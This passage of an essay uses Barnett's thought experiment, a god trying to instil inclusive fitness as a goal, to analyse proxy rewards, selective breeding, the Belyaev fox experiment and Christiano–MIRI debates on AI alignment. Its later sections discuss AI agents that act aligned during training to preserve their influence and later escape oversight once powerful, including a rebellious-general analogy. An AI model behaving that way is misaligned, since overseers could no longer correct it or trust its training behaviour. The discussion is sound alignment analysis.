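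Unlimited planning is not enough if the agent misunderstands its surroundings. In three more experiments, the birds could plan ahead without limit, but each had another handicap. One could not see the worm until they were on the same square. Another could not distinguish between the two squares of a dark room in the middle of its world. The last did not understand that a giant fan would blow it away from the worm. The table converts the published averages into the steps a bird needed per worm.

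| Bird | Hidden worm | Dark room | Fan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves at random | 167 | 227 | 556 |
| Rewarded only for eating worms | 116,000 | 72 | 30 |
| Has the best reward found | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Comparison bird | 9 | 11 | 12 |

The comparison bird in the hidden worm case remembers where it has already looked. In the dark room and fan cases, the comparison bird is the best one that avoids the troublesome squares.

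When the worm was hidden, a bird that wanted exactly what the designer wanted did about 700 times worse than one that moved at random. This is probably because a bird that plans with a false picture of the world settles into a useless habit, while random movement occasionally finds a worm. In the dark room, the bird that wanted only worms kept going in and out on the same side, expecting sometimes to come out on the other. The best reward there included a penalty for being in places where the bird's predictions kept failing, so the bird with that reward took the long way round.

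The rewards that Sorg and colleagues found for the dark room and the fan each worked well in the other world too, which suggests that a good proxy can survive some change of circumstances. But the two worlds are small and very alike. The experimenters also chose the components of each reward because they expected them to help, and found the proportions by running many simulated lives in that reward's world. Their results show that good proxy goals exist for these agents, but a designer with a complicated world and only one chance would have much more trouble finding them.

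### Tastes that correct mistakes

Economists reached a similar conclusion by asking why people get utility, or satisfaction, from anything other than successful descendants. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) prove that in their model, an agent that fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world should care only about descendants. Any extra taste, such as for food or sex, would sometimes lead it to a worse choice. They also show that an agent that handles its information badly generally does better with such tastes.

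In the model, an agent either accepts an option, such as eating something, or rejects it. Accepting leads to success with probability p and rejecting with probability q, where success means living long enough to reproduce. The agent has only rough estimates of p and q. Let Δ be the true difference p − q, and δ the agent's estimate of it. If success is worth 1 to the agent and the act of eating is worth y in itself, the agent eats whenever y + δ is greater than zero. The best value of y satisfies

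*E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0,*

which means that when the agent is torn between eating and not eating, the two really are equally good on average. A taste of zero is right only if the two options are on average equally good whenever the agent judges them so.

In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent always knows it. The true q is always one-third, but the agent's impression of q is pure noise, also anywhere from 0 to 1. Its impressions average one-half, so on average it overrates walking away. Samuelson and Swinkels calculate that the best taste for eating is y = ⅓. It follows from their figures that an agent with no such taste succeeds 50 per cent of the time, one with the taste about 52.5 per cent, and one that knew q 55.6 per cent. The taste therefore makes up a little under half of the success the agent loses by not knowing q.

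On this account, a taste only has to make up for the part of a thing's contribution to fitness that the agent fails to understand, and only in cases where the agent might choose either option. The strength of the taste therefore does not measure how much the thing contributes to fitness. A creature that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship. People can hardly stop themselves from blinking, probably because they are unlikely ever to have reliable information that stopping is a good idea.

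A designer might prefer to supply the missing knowledge instead. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is much harder for evolution than adjusting a taste. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others, selection can favour the better degree of liking, however complicated the chemistry behind it. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health and childbirth would require far more trial and error. An animal also can't easily learn these effects for itself, because it has too few births to tell which foods helped. The economist Arthur Robson has argued that a taste for nutrients gets round this problem.

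A god could perhaps supply more knowledge than evolution can, but the god in Barnett's exercise doesn't know how to write it into a brain. Even if it instilled tastes well, they would have some strange side effects. Samuelson and Swinkels show that the best utility function usually depends on which options are in front of the agent. A hunter's information about the dangers of a hunting trip may be much better than his information about whether he can afford to skip a meal. He therefore does best if he wants a steak within reach more than one he would have to hunt for. A person with such tastes hides the cashews before dinner because he knows he would eat them. In the model, he does better with this inner conflict than without it.

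### Happiness as a signal

*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2005) borrows a model from the economics of employment. In that model, a principal, such as an employer, cannot judge each of an agent's decisions on the spot, so the principal pays the agent by results. In the paper, evolution is the principal, a forager looking for fruit is the agent, and happiness is the reward. The forager can see which trees have fruit and where the dangers are, so it is better to let him choose the route and reward him for the fruit he brings home.

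Two limits shape the reward. The brain can produce only so much happiness, and the forager can't tell two plans apart if their expected happiness differs by too little. Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1 and rises evenly as the harvest goes from nothing to 100 kilos. A plan that brings 52 kilos on average then gives only 0.02 more expected happiness than one that brings 50, a difference he may not notice. Now suppose happiness is 0 below 51 kilos and 1 above. If luck typically moves a harvest by about 5 kilos either way, the better plan has a 58 per cent chance of bringing more than 51 kilos and the worse one 42 per cent. The difference in expected happiness is now 0.16, eight times as large.

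Rayo and Becker prove that a single jump of this kind is the best possible reward in their model, provided it is in the right place. If the trees become so full that a good plan brings 80 kilos, the forager learns almost nothing from a threshold of 51, so the threshold must move. His own past harvests and his neighbours' harvests are evidence of what is possible. Rayo and Becker derive two human habits from this: getting used to good fortune and comparing oneself with others.

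This is awkward for a designer who wants a lasting terminal goal, because the forager doesn't come to value any fixed amount of fruit. He wants to do better than he could have expected, so what satisfied him last year will not satisfy him this year. If he foresees this, he may also have a reason to hold back now to avoid raising his later expectations. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that evolution can reduce this kind of conflict by separating the utility people choose by from the utility they later experience. This may be why people routinely expect more from their choices than they get. The best design for a limited recipient may therefore include false expectations as well as proxy goals.

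### The sleeper's robot and the leash

A designer who can't be present has another reason to leave decisions to the recipient. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and must sleep until then in a refrigerated capsule. The sleeper can't rely on descendants to look after the capsule for four hundred years. A fixed building might protect it, but somebody could decide to run a motorway through the site. The sleeper therefore puts the capsule inside a giant robot that can look for energy and move out of danger. Because the sleeper can't wake up to give instructions, the robot has to make its own plans.

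The sleeper's one purpose for the robot is to keep the sleeper alive. But the robot will need lesser goals to serve that purpose, and some of these may occupy it for a century. It will probably meet other robots, with other sleepers inside, and have to bargain with them for fuel. Dennett allows that it may end up acting against its sleeper's interests, for instance because another robot has talked it into a different mission. A designer who has fallen asleep can do little about this. Dennett told the story to argue about where the meaning of thoughts comes from, and he compared the robot with human beings, whom one can regard as survival machines for their genes.

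In *The Robot's Rebellion*, the cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich also describes people as vehicles for their genes, and he compares the genes' control to a leash. A short leash is a built-in response to a particular situation, such as pulling one's hand away from a flame, while a long leash leaves the response to the vehicle's judgement. Engineers face a similar choice with a Mars rover, because a radio signal takes at least three minutes to get there and a rover at the edge of a cliff can't wait for instructions. Susan Blackmore writes in her review of the book that humans are on a very long leash, and that the vehicle is sometimes like a Mars explorer that has run amok.

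Stanovich thinks people have both kinds of control. An older set of automatic systems responds quickly and on the whole serves the genes. A newer analytic system can reason about almost anything. According to Metapsychology's review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, he explains the newer system by saying that problems became too complex for fixed responses. But the analytic system also lets people notice when an impulse would not get them what they want on reflection, and override it. For example, a man who uses contraception with a partner he loves is making good use of an ability that evolved because it served his genes.

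The more freedom a designer gives an agent, the more the choice of goal matters. A robot that can plan well and has four centuries to act can do much more damage with a bad goal than a moth that flies toward light.

### When the recipient learns to plan

The case for proxy goals rests on the recipient's limitations, which may not last. Children grow up, and species and robots may become cleverer. The reasons for using proxies then weaken, but the recipient still has those goals and is better at achieving them in ways the designer did not foresee. In the twenty-step example, the animal that wants meals still eats the berry even if it foresees the harm.

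Sorg and colleagues don't test this case, because they searched for a new reward at each planning depth and never gave a far-sighted bird the reward they had tuned for a short-sighted one. A bird with a strong taste for novelty would presumably keep exploring empty corridors even after it could plan a path straight to the worm.

The designer could keep changing the reward as the recipient improves. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) describes a method that adjusts an agent's reward during its lifetime in response to what happens. A designer who does this has to stay in control, which the sleeper in the capsule can't do. The recipient may also object. Yudkowsky imagines a person answering a proposal to care only about fitness with "Where's the fun in that?" Someone who already loves music and good food will judge the proposal by those loves.

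A designer could also make the proxies temporary. In the dark-room experiment, the best reward included a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, and the bonus shrank as the bird gained experience. A designer might similarly give a child an appetite that faded as the child came to understand nutrition. For this to help, the recipient must have another goal to guide it when the appetite fades, and the designer wants that goal to be fitness. The designer therefore still has to solve the original problem of getting the concept of fitness into the recipient's mind and attaching value to it. The appetite also has to fade at the right time, because a child who loses it before understanding nutrition may starve.

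Barnett's god probably can't avoid proxies entirely. Its humans will be as intelligent as people today, but they will still start life as babies, and a baby can't work out that drinking milk will help it have grandchildren. Adults, however, can plan over decades and look up what biologists know, so caring about fitness directly would disadvantage them much less than it would have disadvantaged their ancestors.

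The god's best choice also depends on its goal. The optimal reward problem scores an agent by results. By that standard, a god who wanted only many descendants could accept any mixture of tastes that produced them, at least while circumstances stayed the same, but Barnett's stricter test rules this out.

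## Selecting and breeding for the goal

Barnett's god can start with selection, the process that gave people their current proxy goals. Both of its selection schemes would probably change people a great deal, but neither would be likely to make them care about inclusive fitness.

### Punishing contraception

Barnett first proposes selecting strongly against proxy goals wherever they stop serving fitness. For example, the god would make sure that anyone who used contraception left fewer descendants.

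Contraception already has this effect, which is why people use it. Barnett objects that the desire for sex is far older than contraceptives, and that a penalty that arrives later does not remove it. The god could go further and make anyone who used a condom permanently infertile. This might put some people off condoms, because most people want children to some extent. But people who choose to have vasectomies would probably welcome the infertility.

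If people differed genetically in how they felt about contraception, the penalty would change the population over many generations. Barnett expects the result to be an aversion to contraception. A man who finds condoms disgusting may have ten children without caring about his genes. He may also turn down a chance to donate sperm, and let his sister's children go hungry. The aversion removes one way of having sex without reproducing, but it doesn't make people pursue inclusive fitness in other ways.

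### A model with three inherited types

A simple model makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose a population contains three types of people, and each type breeds true:

- The *fitness type* values inclusive fitness for its own sake.
- The *sex type* values sex.
- The *aversion type* values sex and dislikes contraception.

If a type makes up a share p of the population and has w surviving children per person, its share in the next generation is

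*p′ = p × w / w̄,*

where w̄ is the average number of surviving children per person in the whole population.

Before anyone invents contraception, all three types have the same number of children, so w / w̄ = 1 for each and their shares change only by chance. If one person in 10,000 belongs to the fitness type, that type has a 1 in 10,000 chance of eventually taking over. Selection won't help the god in this world, however long it waits, because the types differ only in what they would do if contraceptives existed.

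Suppose contraceptives arrive, and the sex type has half as many children as the others. If we leave out the aversion type for now, the fitness type doubles relative to the sex type in each generation. It makes up 45 per cent of the population after 13 generations and 62 per cent after 14, which is about 350 years. A god watching the birth figures would think the plan had worked very well.

The aversion type spoils this, because its members also avoid contraception and have just as many children. Both types multiply by the same factor, so the ratio between them never changes. The table shows the results when the fitness and aversion types each begin at 1 in 10,000, and when the aversion type begins at 1 in 100 instead.

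| Aversion type's initial share | Generations with contraception | Fitness type | Aversion type | Sex type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 97.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 | 38% | 38% | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 21 | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 0.6% | 56% | 43% |
| 1 in 100 | 14 | 1.0% | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 21 | 1.0% | 99.0% | under 0.01% |

The second starting point is more realistic. An aversion to contraception might need only a small change to a reaction people already have, such as disgust. Valuing fitness from birth would need both an inborn concept of fitness and a motive to pursue it, which far fewer mutations could produce. The factor of 100 is invented, and it probably understates how much rarer the fitness type would be.

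The god could try to break the tie by creating situations in which the two types behave differently. For example, it could open sperm banks, which the fitness type would visit eagerly and the aversion type would mostly ignore. If the fitness type started at one-hundredth of the aversion type's numbers and this gave it 5 per cent more children, it would need about 94 generations, or more than 2,000 years, to catch up.

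In that time, a fourth type could appear that dislikes contraception and also enjoys donating sperm, with each taste serving as a proxy goal. It would do as well as the fitness type until the god created another situation that separated them. The fitness type gains a lasting advantage only if the god keeps creating situations that no collection of tastes can handle, and makes each one last long enough for the types' shares to change. The fitness type would also have to know what to do in every new situation. With limited information it would sometimes miscalculate, and types with suitable tastes could then overtake it.

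### Asking couples whether they will have a child

Barnett's third proposal, which he calls insane, tries to breed the concept into people before breeding them to care about it. The god starts with humans who have language. When a couple are about to have sex, it asks them whether they think this will lead to offspring. It sometimes clones those who are right and sometimes kills those who are wrong. After many generations, people should be born with a sixth sense for whether sex will produce a child.

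Barnett recognizes that most people would probably give up sex for fear of answering wrong. His remedy is time travel, since the god needs to know only whether people have the ability. Presumably the god asks its question, waits to see whether a child is born, and then returns to a moment before it asked. It kills or clones people then, so nobody remembers a test.

The scoring also needs care, which Barnett does not discuss. Suppose that 3 out of every 100 acts of sex lead to a child. Someone who always answers "no" is right 97 times. Someone with a real but imperfect sense of which acts are fertile might answer "yes" for two of the three fertile acts and for five of the others, and so be right only 94 times. A god that treated all right answers alike would breed people who always said "no". To prevent this, it could count a correct "yes" about 32 times as heavily as a correct "no".

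Once the sixth sense exists, the god selects for people who use it. Those who have sex that produces no offspring risk death, and those whose sex does produce offspring may be cloned. If people found out about this rule, they could pass just by being cautious. A well-informed person who wanted to maximise inclusive fitness would do best to get cloned as often as possible, even if that meant deceiving the god, because a clone carries all of a person's genes and so counts twice as much as a child.

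If the plan worked, people would want sex only when it would lead to conception. Many mammals are already close to this. A ewe normally accepts a ram only when she is in heat, around the time she can conceive, and nobody thinks she values her genes. Barnett similarly says of his own scheme that the god has selected for valuing sex that leads to offspring, not for valuing inclusive fitness.

A god could add more tests about brothers and cousins. Barnett expects these to instil additional, separate drives, such as wanting a lot of reproductive sex, disapproving of other sex, and caring about siblings roughly as much as children and about cousins somewhat less. Such people would resemble fitness maximisers more closely than people today do. But if somebody offered them a new way to spread their genes that involved no sex and no relatives they knew, they would have no particular reason to take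 it.

### What a breeder can change

Both schemes run into limits that animal breeders know well. Most traits that interest breeders depend on many genes, so the population does not fall into neat types. For these traits, breeders use the breeder's equation:

*R = h² × S.*

S is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and that of the whole population. R is how far the next generation's average moves. The heritability h² is the proportion of the variation that comes from the additive effects of genes. Suppose the god scores people's fondness for babies, finds an average of 50, and lets only a group with an average of 70 have children. If h² is 0.4, the next generation will average 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 58.

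The equation describes how fast a breeder can shift a trait using variation that already exists. If everybody equally lacks an inborn concept of fitness, no parents are better than others to breed from, and R is zero. The god would have to wait for mutations or select on a related trait that does vary.

Suppose, generously, that people do vary slightly in an inborn concern for fitness. The god still can't see this concern, so it has to choose parents by a visible trait, such as fondness for babies. Measured in standard deviations, the change in the hidden trait is then

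*change in hidden trait = i × h(visible) × h(hidden) × r(genetic),*

where i is S in standard deviations, each h is the square root of the trait's heritability, and r(genetic) is the correlation between the genetic influences on the two traits. If the two traits are equally heritable and this correlation is 0.1, the hidden concern for fitness changes only a tenth as fast as it would if the god could select for it directly. Fondness for babies meanwhile rises at full speed. The god would get people who adore babies, including other people's, long before it got people who cared about their genes.

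### The farm foxes

But breeding can quickly change an animal's attitude to another creature. The best-known example is an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started in Siberia in 1959 with 30 male and 100 female foxes from fur farms. Lyudmila Trut, who took over after he died, described the first forty years in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

Belyaev and his colleagues tried to select foxes only for tameness. They tested each cub repeatedly, for example by offering it food while trying to stroke it, and gave it a final grade at seven or eight months old. Class III foxes fled or bit. Class II foxes let people handle them but showed no friendliness. Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation, the experimenters needed a new top class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do.

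Elite foxes made up 18 per cent of the cubs in the tenth generation and 35 per cent in the twentieth. By the time Trut wrote, after 30 to 35 generations and about 45,000 foxes, the figure was 70 to 80 per cent. The experimenters did not train the animals and strictly limited their contact with people, so that any tameness would be inherited.

The breeder's equation helps to explain the speed. Trut estimated that genes accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in how defensively the foxes reacted to an experimenter. She and her colleagues typically bred from no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. If tameness varied the way height does, these parents would have averaged about 1.7 standard deviations above the population mean. The next generation would then be about 0.35 × 1.7 = 0.6 standard deviations tamer. Ten generations at that rate would take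 the average fox well beyond the tamest animals in the original population, although progress usually slows as breeders use up the genetic variation.

The foxes also changed in ways nobody had selected for. Some had white patches, floppy ears or curled tails, and later ones had shorter legs and tails. Many biologists took this as evidence that selection for tameness by itself produces a set of physical changes called the domestication syndrome.

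Kathryn Lord and colleagues (2019) dispute this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced the animals' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs from the 1920s show tame foxes there, and some of the supposedly new coat patterns already existed. Rare traits could also have become common by chance, because the experiment started with few foxes. Lord and colleagues conclude that the experiment is poor evidence for the syndrome.

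Selection made the Siberian foxes tamer, but their history makes the experiment less encouraging for a designer that wants to instil a new goal. Belyaev began with farm foxes whose ancestors had lived near people for decades, and some of them were already fairly calm. He amplified an existing trait, whereas nobody has found a person with an inborn concern for inclusive fitness for breeding to amplify.

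### Is tameness a goal?

Belyaev may not have given his foxes a goal. Tameness may be only a disposition, a standing tendency to react in a certain way. A fox that doesn't run from an approaching hand isn't necessarily trying to achieve anything, whereas an agent with a goal will look for new means when the usual ones fail.

Some of the changes Trut described suggest reduced fear, which makes a fox calmer without giving it a new desire. Cubs from the unselected population become fearful at about six weeks, while cubs from the tame line do so at nine weeks or later, which gives the tame cubs longer to get used to people. After 12 generations of selection, the tame foxes' blood contained a little more than half the usual level of certain stress hormones.

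But an elite fox doesn't just stay calm; it also whimpers until somebody comes. Trut reports that several foxes escaped from the farm and came back days later, though they may have returned for food. Still, it seems reasonable to say that an elite fox wants human company for its own sake, since the experimenters hadn't trained it with rewards. If so, selection can instil a modest terminal goal.

The foxes wanted the company of a person standing in front of the cage, whom they could see and smell. They didn't have to understand Belyaev's purposes. Wanting people's company doesn't mean wanting them to flourish, and a fox would presumably be just as pleased to see a bad person as a good one.

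Similarly, a border collie will herd sheep, and sometimes children, without knowing what a farmer needs sheep for. One forum commenter said that domestication took a long time in each species and is still incomplete. Thousands of years of breeding have produced dogs that generally love people, but breeders have had little reason to produce a dog that wants whatever its owner would want on reflection, and no obvious way to recognise one.

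### Breeding humans for friendliness

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has given the most prominent defence of breeding as a way to instil goals. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a list of responses to Eliezer Yudkowsky, he calls natural selection a fairly weak analogy for training an AI, mainly because people can shape the training deliberately. He thinks animal breeding is a better analogy, and that it supports a different and much more tentative conclusion than natural selection does.

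Christiano imagines a programme that breeds humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to be corrected by others). He thinks the resulting humans would quite likely have both traits, at least within the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the currently friendly humans ran the programme carefully and continuously, he thinks it might plausibly break down only "at a level very far beyond current human abilities".

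He offers these claims mostly without argument, but the case for the more modest one is strong. People differ in friendliness, the differences are partly genetic, and other people are quite good at noticing them. Those were the only conditions Belyaev needed. Inclusive fitness as a personal goal meets none of them, so Christiano may be right about friendliness and Barnett right about fitness. A designer who can choose between goals would do well to choose one that some recipients already have.

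A commenter on Christiano's list suggested that the trait might even strengthen itself, because people tend to see their own strong traits as virtues and want more of them. Altruistic people often try to become more altruistic, and selfish people try to get rid of what they see as soft-hearted weaknesses. The commenter therefore expected people from a line bred for friendliness to use their intelligence to extend that friendliness. This seems true of many traits that people are proud of. It is less true of anxiety or a quick temper, which people often dislike in themselves, so a god would need to know in advance how people would feel about the trait it gave them.

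Christiano's bolder claim depends on the breeders keeping up in intelligence with the people they breed. Barnett's god stays at present-day intelligence, but Christiano's breeders come from the improved population and check each generation before it becomes much cleverer than they are. Elsewhere in the list, Christiano argues that AI training also involves no sudden leap from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training as intelligence gradually increases. The weakness is that the scheme also produces the breeders, who will probably not notice a subtle fault they share with the people they are judging, such as friendliness that extends only to their own kind.

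### Traits that nobody monitors

Yudkowsky and Soares again compared AI training with natural selection in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the online discussion that followed, a critic whom others call Zack quoted Christiano's passage and asked for MIRI's response. A MIRI staff member whom others call Duncan answered in a personal capacity, without first showing the answer to Yudkowsky or Soares. This is probably Duncan Sabien, who has endorsed the book elsewhere.

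The staff member replied that developers can shape an AI only in the respects they know how to test, and that the rest can go in any direction. The main example was the tiger, which is bright orange but lives among green plants. Deer and its other prey are bad at telling orange from green, so selection made tigers hard for them to see but did not shape how tigers look to humans. Similarly, breeding bulldogs and pugs for their faces also gave them breathing problems that the breeders did not want.

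Another participant objected that the tiger is a success story. Selection worked on visibility to prey, and prey can't see the tiger well despite its strange colour. By this analogy, developers would succeed on everything they cared about and get harmless oddities elsewhere. The objector expected the reply that developers will overlook some things that turn out to matter. Zack thought this needed more argument, because some oddities do little damage, such as AI systems getting people to use the word "delve" more often.

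For Barnett's god, the unmonitored trait that matters is motive. The god can observe who sleeps with whom and count the babies, but it wants to change why people have them. It cannot see motives, just as a deer cannot see that fur is orange, so selecting on behaviour lets motives vary as long as the behaviour stays the same.

The staff member also conceded that dog breeders start with a familiar animal whose traits vary in fairly predictable ways, and that each generation differs only a little from the last, while modern AIs are much stranger and less constrained. Barnett's god has the dog breeder's advantage because it is breeding humans. It would probably get few complete surprises of the tiger kind. The surprises it did get would mostly be familiar human motives, such as wanting approval or enjoying small children.

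### The preference for simple solutions

Zack disputed another part of the reply. The staff member had argued that very many different minds could pass the same tests, so developers have little reason to expect the one they intended. Zack answered that the number of possibilities doesn't settle the question, because learning in neural networks favours simple functions, meaning simple rules for getting from inputs to outputs. People similarly favour simple explanations. If a tree hides the middle of a box, they assume there is one box behind it, even though two boxes of the same height and colour would look exactly the same.

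He also cited experimental results. Draxler and colleagues (2018) found that separate training runs tend to reach solutions connected by a continuous path of equally good solutions. Moschella and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained on different data developed such similar internal representations that one network could use another's. Zack concluded that the results of training are much more regular than people might have guessed in 2006. He thought the real difficulty in aligning a highly intelligent AI is knowing which data would imply the behaviour one wants.

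The staff member accepted that the preference for simplicity is real but did not think it strong enough to remove the problem. A colleague at MIRI added that nobody knows which simple function fits the data best, and that this function may look strange to a human. Both sides agreed that developers do not know how to choose tests that pick out only the goal they want. They still disagreed about whether counting the possible minds is a fair way to explain the danger. Zack seems right that it is not, unless one also considers how likely the process is to find each mind.

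A preference for simplicity would help a designer when the intended goal is the simplest one that passes the tests. This may be so for friendliness, because a person who likes other people needs fewer motives than one who dislikes them but pretends not to. The preference would hurt Barnett's god, because disliking condoms and loving babies are much simpler than the intended goal of valuing every relative's reproduction in proportion to relatedness. In the three-type model, this preference would appear as the aversion type's head start. Barnett similarly says that the shallow correlates of fitness are easier to learn than fitness itself.

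### Recipients who gain power

Another commenter objected that the breeding analogy leaves out the change from hunting and gathering to modern technology, which gave people many new ways to satisfy their desires without serving fitness. An AI that goes from answering questions to being able to take over would go through a similar change, which dogs never have.

The commenter also argued that nobody can test for this change in advance. Testers could increase the recipient's power slowly, but the commenter compared this to giving battalions one at a time to a rebellious general, who behaves well until he has enough to rebel. Testers could also try to trick the recipient into believing that it already has great power, but the commenter argued that this would fail too, just as a person would not believe experimenters who told him he was now God-Emperor of the galaxy.

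A breeder who has only seen weak recipients has little evidence of what strong ones would do. The commenter's objection to breeding supports this point but goes too far, in treating it as essentially guaranteed that a newly powerful agent would find better ways to satisfy its preferences without human oversight. Whether it would depends on what those preferences are. A person who really is friendly and wants others to be able to correct them may not want to escape oversight, even with the means to do so.

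Christiano accepts that, above some level of ability, AI agents with a very wide range of motives would perform well in training because doing so preserves their influence. Similarly, people in a breeding programme who understood how it worked and wanted children would act friendly while the breeders were choosing, whatever they felt about others. Foxes can't do this, which is one reason Belyaev's results are easier to trust than similar results with humans would be.

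Barnett's god faces less risk than most designers because its humans can never become more powerful than it is. But contraception gave people a new ability after their desires had formed. A god that bred people in a world of farms and villages would face the same problem when they invented something else, unless it kept breeding them afterwards.

### Dogs as intelligent as gods

A forum post from 2026 makes the fullest case for comparing AI training with selective breeding. It argues that dogs should be judged by their behaviour in the homes and fields where they lived, because breeders selected them for good behaviour there. Critics who complain that humans don't maximise fitness in every possible environment are therefore using the wrong standard, according to the post. It concludes that dogs are somewhat reassuring when judged in the environments they were bred for. Compared with wolves,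 they have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing a human face triggers a strong response of the bonding hormone oxytocin. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of the exceptions are breeds that people selected for aggression.

The post then asks what a dog would do if it became vastly more intelligent than humans but kept its psychology. It might build a paradise for dogs and fill it with ideal owners who loved and played with them more than any human could. It might ignore the existing owners, forcibly alter them, or even kill them. The dog's love of owners would be real, but it would be a proxy for what the breeders wanted, and the dog could now satisfy that love without them. The post agrees with Christiano that breeders could reduce this risk by improving the dogs' goals as their intelligence grew, since such a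 large increase would take many generations.

The post also stresses that breeders are free to choose what to reward. Natural selection gave people brains that sometimes make cruelty or cheating feel good, and parents have to raise their children despite this. A breeder can select against such pleasures from the start and favour traits that would never have survived in the wild, as teacup dogs show.

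But the post is as pessimistic as Barnett about what matters most to his god, which is whether the people it breeds would share its goal. The post agrees with Yudkowsky that the human genome contains no explicit concept of inclusive fitness, and adds that the dog genome contains no concept of the behaviour humans would want from an ideal companion. It therefore considers it practically hopeless to expect an evolved organism to share its designer's true objective perfectly. It is more optimistic about AI, mainly because AI training can instil complex concepts far more precisely than breeding can. A breeder who wants people to care about such a concept would have to let them learn it during their lives.

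## Supplying the concept and attaching value to it

People who learn the concept of fitness during their lives already have desires by the time they learn it. Before a teenager can follow a lesson on relatedness, genes have built the parts of the brain that make some things feel good and others bad. A god who wants people to have an inborn love of fitness must therefore prepare the brain to value an idea it does not yet contain.

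Lacking the concept of fitness is probably not the only reason people don't put fitness first. Our ancestors could certainly think about grandchildren, and the number of surviving grandchildren tracks fitness much better than a taste for fruit does. Yet one forum commenter felt perhaps slightly happier imagining two grandchildren than none, and worse imagining a hundred, partly because they like calm and comfort. The commenter thought that someone who cared only about the number of grandchildren would have had higher fitness. Limited foresight may explain why selection did not produce such people, or genes may have no way of attaching value to an idea, even one that every adult has.

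### What genes can wire up in advance

Alex Turner defends this explanation in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He starts with a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will probably learn what a tree is, but before training nobody can predict where in the network the concept will form or how the network will encode it. So the programmer can't write code in advance that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are.

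Turner thinks that genes face the same obstacle. People probably form their concepts in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he thinks starts out in a random state. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person. He infers that although genes help build the whole adult brain, including all its concepts, they cannot specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death and then makes that person afraid. Nor, in his view, can they specify circuits that detect thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner or another person's higher status.

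Genes can build detectors for sights and smells because the nerves from the eyes and nose follow a predictable route. Turner does not object to the idea of an inborn circuit that releases a reward in response to cute faces.

Concepts may always form in the same positions relative to each other, which would let a circuit locate the concept of a person by its distance from the areas that recognise shapes. Turner objects that people blind from birth also care about others, even though their brains are organised so differently that such a circuit would miss the concept. A commenter did not find this decisive, because nobody knows how the brain's physical layout corresponds to its concepts.

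Turner first put the probability that evolution had found a way round the obstacle at less than 4 per cent. In October 2024 he raised it to 30 per cent because AI researchers had developed gradient routing, a method of confining some of what a neural network learns to a chosen part of the network. If genes can do something similar in the cortex, some concepts might have a predictable location there.

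### Picking out a concept without its address

Several people replied to Turner that genes don't need the address. One commenter imagined genes that store ten crude pictures of trees. Once the brain has developed, some mechanism finds the cell that responds most strongly to all ten and attaches a reward to it. The pictures only have to single out one of the concepts the brain has already learned, so they don't have to define a tree. The commenter thought genes could pick out death in a similar way, as the thing that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to act.

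Another participant doubted this, because adults often have to tell children that death is bad and not just a long sleep. If people had an inborn aversion that attached to the concept of death once they learned it, children should fear death as soon as they understood it. People can also work out that death would frustrate their other wishes. The participant would hate to have an arm turn into a balloon animal, although people never evolved a specific aversion to that.

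A third commenter described a more realistic method, "proxy matching", in which a crude inborn detector responds to something that usually accompanies the target and guides a learned circuit that later becomes much more discriminating. For example, people rarely feel attracted to those they grew up with (the Westermarck effect). The inborn mechanism apparently identifies close relatives by how familiar they were in childhood, so it can fail when siblings grow up apart. Turner does not count such cases against his argument, because the mechanism responds to familiar people without having to locate the concept of a sibling.

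Genes may also work through the body. Animals had systems for regulating hunger and danger long before they had a large cortex. When someone sees a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, these older systems produce fear, and the cortex learns to predict the bodily changes. This links the thought to the fear without any gene having to locate the thought. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this more, but he asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts. Quintin Pope, whose discussions with Turner led to the essay, expects all such mechanisms to fail quickly as concepts get further from the senses.

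Part of this dispute is about what counts as "directly" specifying a value. One commenter more usefully asked whether a genetic change could alter how people think about one thing, such as seeking power, without affecting anything else. If such changes exist, a breeder could select for them without knowing how they work.

### How inborn circuits could steer learned ones

In *Intro to brain like AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, explains in more detail how genes might get around the problem. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and learns concepts from scratch, and a Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contains inborn circuits for reactions such as hunger and fear. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that the inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code to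 describe, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants.

Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks you are stupid. You need a lot of learned knowledge about Rita, politics and language to notice the insult, but noticing it has to trigger an inborn desire for people to like you. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he compares learned knowledge to a vast number of unlabelled data entries. He uses the term "symbol grounding problem" for the difficulty of getting the right entries to trigger the right inborn reactions.

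He illustrates one solution with filial imprinting, the process by which a young bird becomes attached to an object, normally its mother, soon after hatching. His sketch for a gosling has four steps:

1. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude inborn image detector responds to anything that looks roughly like a mother.
2. The detector sends a teaching signal to a learning circuit, which Byrnes calls the MOMMY assessor. The signal adjusts the circuit to respond strongly to whatever the gosling is looking at.
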